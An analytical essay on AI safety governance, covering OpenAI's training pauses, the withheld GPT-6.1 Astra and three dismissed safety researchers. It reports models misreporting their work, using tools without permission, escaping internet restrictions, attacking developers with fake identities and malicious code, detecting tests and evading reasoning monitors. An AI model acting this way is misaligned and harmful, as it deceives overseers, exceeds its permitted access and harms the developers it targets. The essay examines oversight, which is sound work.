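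OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible for the break-in. In August it announced that it had paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also stopped advanced models from running code in its research systems, then let that work resume case by case. Help Net Security adds that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

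In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

OpenAI stopped testing for only three days over the crashed server but stopped training for 11 days over the question to a chatbot, a much less alarming incident. The company's leaders had presumably learned that small escapes can lead to large ones, and they knew that lawmakers and journalists were now watching. Either would explain the change, and both probably contributed.

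Despite the pauses, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after restarting the large run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Altman predicted the same day that future releases would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Alignment means whether a model does what people intend.

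### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Altman's prediction was soon tested when OpenAI announced on September 28 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October and was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done for a user. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These details come from a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. News reports didn't establish who made the final decision or whether Kolter's committee took part.

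Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness", and told CBS News that the model was less lazy than earlier ones, an improvement customers would have liked. The two qualities are closely connected because an agent has to be persistent enough not to give up as soon as a website rejects its password, but that persistence becomes dangerous if the agent goes looking for somebody else's password.

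According to Mowshowitz's summary of a CNBC interview, which may not reflect Altman's exact wording, Altman described the decision not to ship the model as part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If the summary is right, the safety and commercial objections were largely the same. Businesses don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so an executive who cared only about revenue might also have held the model back.

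OpenAI still gave something up when it scrapped Astra 6.1. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson doubts the announcement was a stunt to make OpenAI's technology look powerful, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

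But OpenAI was in a good position to skip a version. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and remained on sale. OpenAI also sold a smaller, cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and later replaced it with a version at the same price, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on November 17, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time.

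It is hard to tell what standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, because the models OpenAI did sell had similar faults. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra had created fake identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into their projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

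GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra either. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the two similar on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

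One explanation is that OpenAI judges a new model by whether it is much worse than the one it already sells. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in both areas that Jain mentioned, while GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly as good overall. This comparison is easier than deciding what is safe in absolute terms. But a more capable model with the same faults could do more damage, and each model in a series could pass while being slightly worse than the last. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because newer models are better at recognising tests, which makes the tests more misleading.

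Independent academics mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but wanted outsiders to be able to check it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem. Both commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

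### Three dismissals in October

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at about the time it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The dispute became public in early October. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, one of the outside groups that examined the break-in.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that its reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. In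 KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it hadn't fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

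Outsiders can't tell whether the firings were justified without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company that gives safety researchers access to its most sensitive systems has to be able to dismiss people who misuse that access. But people can't easily defend themselves if nobody tells them what they are accused of doing. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI didn't comment at all. Their silence is consistent with the researchers' fear that the dismissals would discourage dissent, but employees may also have ordinary reasons not to discuss a personnel matter.

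OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism until then. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. He was also one of the more outspoken people at the company about the difficulty of monitoring Astra. None of this proves that he lost his job because of his criticism, but the possibility could deter colleagues from objecting to the next launch.

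The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt releases, but that power can't protect an employee from dismissal, even though the committee may rely on employees to learn that a release is dangerous.

### Whether formal power mattered

No one at an AI company is known to have stopped a launch that the chief executive still wanted. Google's reviewers and ChatGPT's testers objected to launches but didn't have enough support to stop them. Anthropic's leaders restricted Mythos themselves. Altman publicly agreed with withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks after saying that safety would set the pace of releases.

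The simplest reading is that the outcome depends on whether the chief executive agrees, and that formal power has little effect. The Bing tests support part of this, since Microsoft could ignore an approval right as long as it controlled the product.

But executives may also agree because they expect to lose. A chief executive who knows that Kolter's committee will refuse a model may find it less embarrassing to withdraw the model first and call the decision normal. A veto that worked perfectly would therefore produce no public confrontations. The lack of pushback that Kolter described is consistent with such a veto, but equally consistent with a committee that avoids difficult fights.

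The most informative evidence would be a case where a committee asked for a long delay to a profitable model and the chief executive argued against it in writing. OpenAI could probably say, without revealing secrets, whether either of Kolter's two delays was like that.

Formal power may also affect a launch before anyone objects. Jain manages the people who test OpenAI's models, so his or her opinion can influence a launch without a right to block it. Whether this influence is enough depends on who holds the job, and the previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in.

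### Poor products and public scandals

Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was so good at something dangerous, even though companies badly wanted the model. That decision is inconsistent with the cynical view that companies stop a launch only when the product is bad anyway. The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that view, because the model's faults would have annoyed customers.

The other cynical theory is that companies hold back only after a scandal. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed the break-in, and so did the Astra decision. OpenAI announced that decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The same day, Florida's attorney general publicised a request for a court to halt ChatGPT's development. The 2025 ChatGPT update also fits this theory, since OpenAI ignored its testers until the public complained.

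Kolter's two delays are a partial exception. He testified about them ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so they can't have been a response to it. Mythos also came earlier. Companies therefore sometimes hold back without a recent public disaster, but to confirm this, outsiders have to rely on what the companies and their directors have said.

Scandals seem to make a company stop for smaller problems, but this caution may fade as people forget what happened, as it did in the MIT group's simulations of NASA.

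The delays have also been short. Mythos reached the general public after about four months, and the gap left by GPT-6.1 Astra lasted only weeks. No leading AI company is publicly known to have permanently given up a major product because its safety team objected. Jackson argues that the financial incentives are too strong for private companies to make these decisions alone, and wants governments to assess models before release. OpenAI's good decision in September doesn't refute this, because competitors could have taken its customers, and a company with less money or a weaker product might have chosen differently.

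### Disputes nobody hears about

These cases are also a biased sample. A company has little reason to announce that its safety team persuaded a product manager to drop a dangerous feature, and few people find out when an executive overrules a safety team and nothing goes wrong. The public mostly hears about objections that a company wants credit for, and about overrides that led to an accident, a leak or a lawsuit.

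The cases that become public can give a distorted picture of how often safety staff win. Suppose they object to 40 launches and stop 20, or 50%. If the company announces four of those stops and one override leaks, outsiders will think that safety staff win 80% of disputes. If it announces one stop and four overrides leak, they will think the figure is 20%.

Some of the most successful vetoes wouldn't appear even in a company's own records, because a product team that expects a refusal may never propose the launch.

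The sample is also biased between companies, because a company that is open about its mistakes can look worse than one that hides them. OpenAI appears most often because it went through a trial, made agreements with two attorneys general and published detailed accounts of some of its failures. xAI and Google DeepMind hardly appear in the 2026 cases. They may have had fewer disputes or kept them quieter.

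Even OpenAI's openness has limits. Jackson writes that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. If the October dismissals make employees more reluctant to talk to outsiders, fewer overrides will leak, and OpenAI's record will look better even if its decisions haven't improved.

A company could fix much of this by publishing how many launches its safety staff reviewed each year, how many they objected to, and how many of those went ahead anyway. It wouldn't need to name the products. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general an annual public report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain wants the first one to explain when and how the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers. OpenAI hadn't published that report by September 2026.

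| Case | Who objected | Their power | Decision | What followed | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Risk reviewers | Advice | Launched as an experiment | Google kept developing it | Employees' accounts, partly disputed |
| Bing tests, around the end of 2022 | No known objection beforehand | Joint board's approval right | Microsoft tested without approval | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Good on the main fact |
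| GPT-4o, 2024 | Employees, about rushed testing | Advice | Launched | OpenAI denied cutting corners | Mostly anonymous employees |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | Advice | Launched | Withdrawn within days | Good: OpenAI admitted the mistake |
| Meta's risk reviews, 2025 | Unclear | Reviewers had an approval right | Automated most reviews | Fewer launches needed a person's agreement | News report; no single launch to examine |
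| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Apparently Anthropic's leaders | Final decision | Restricted to partners | General release in June | Mostly Anthropic's own account |
| Committee's two delays, by May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Requested delays | No pushback, according to Kolter | Sworn, but without names or dates |
| Preparedness team, July 2026 | No public objection to a launch | Assessment and advice | Work divided by subject | OpenAI denies disbanding the team | Disputed |
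| Training pauses, August and September 2026 | Not named | Unclear | Training stopped, then resumed | More monitoring and less internet access | OpenAI's announcements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal researchers and the head of safety | Final decision-maker unclear | Withheld | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November | Good on the decision, poor on who made it |
| Dismissals, autumn 2026 | Three safety researchers, about monitoring | Advice and public criticism | Fired | Fears of a chilling effect | Two conflicting accounts |
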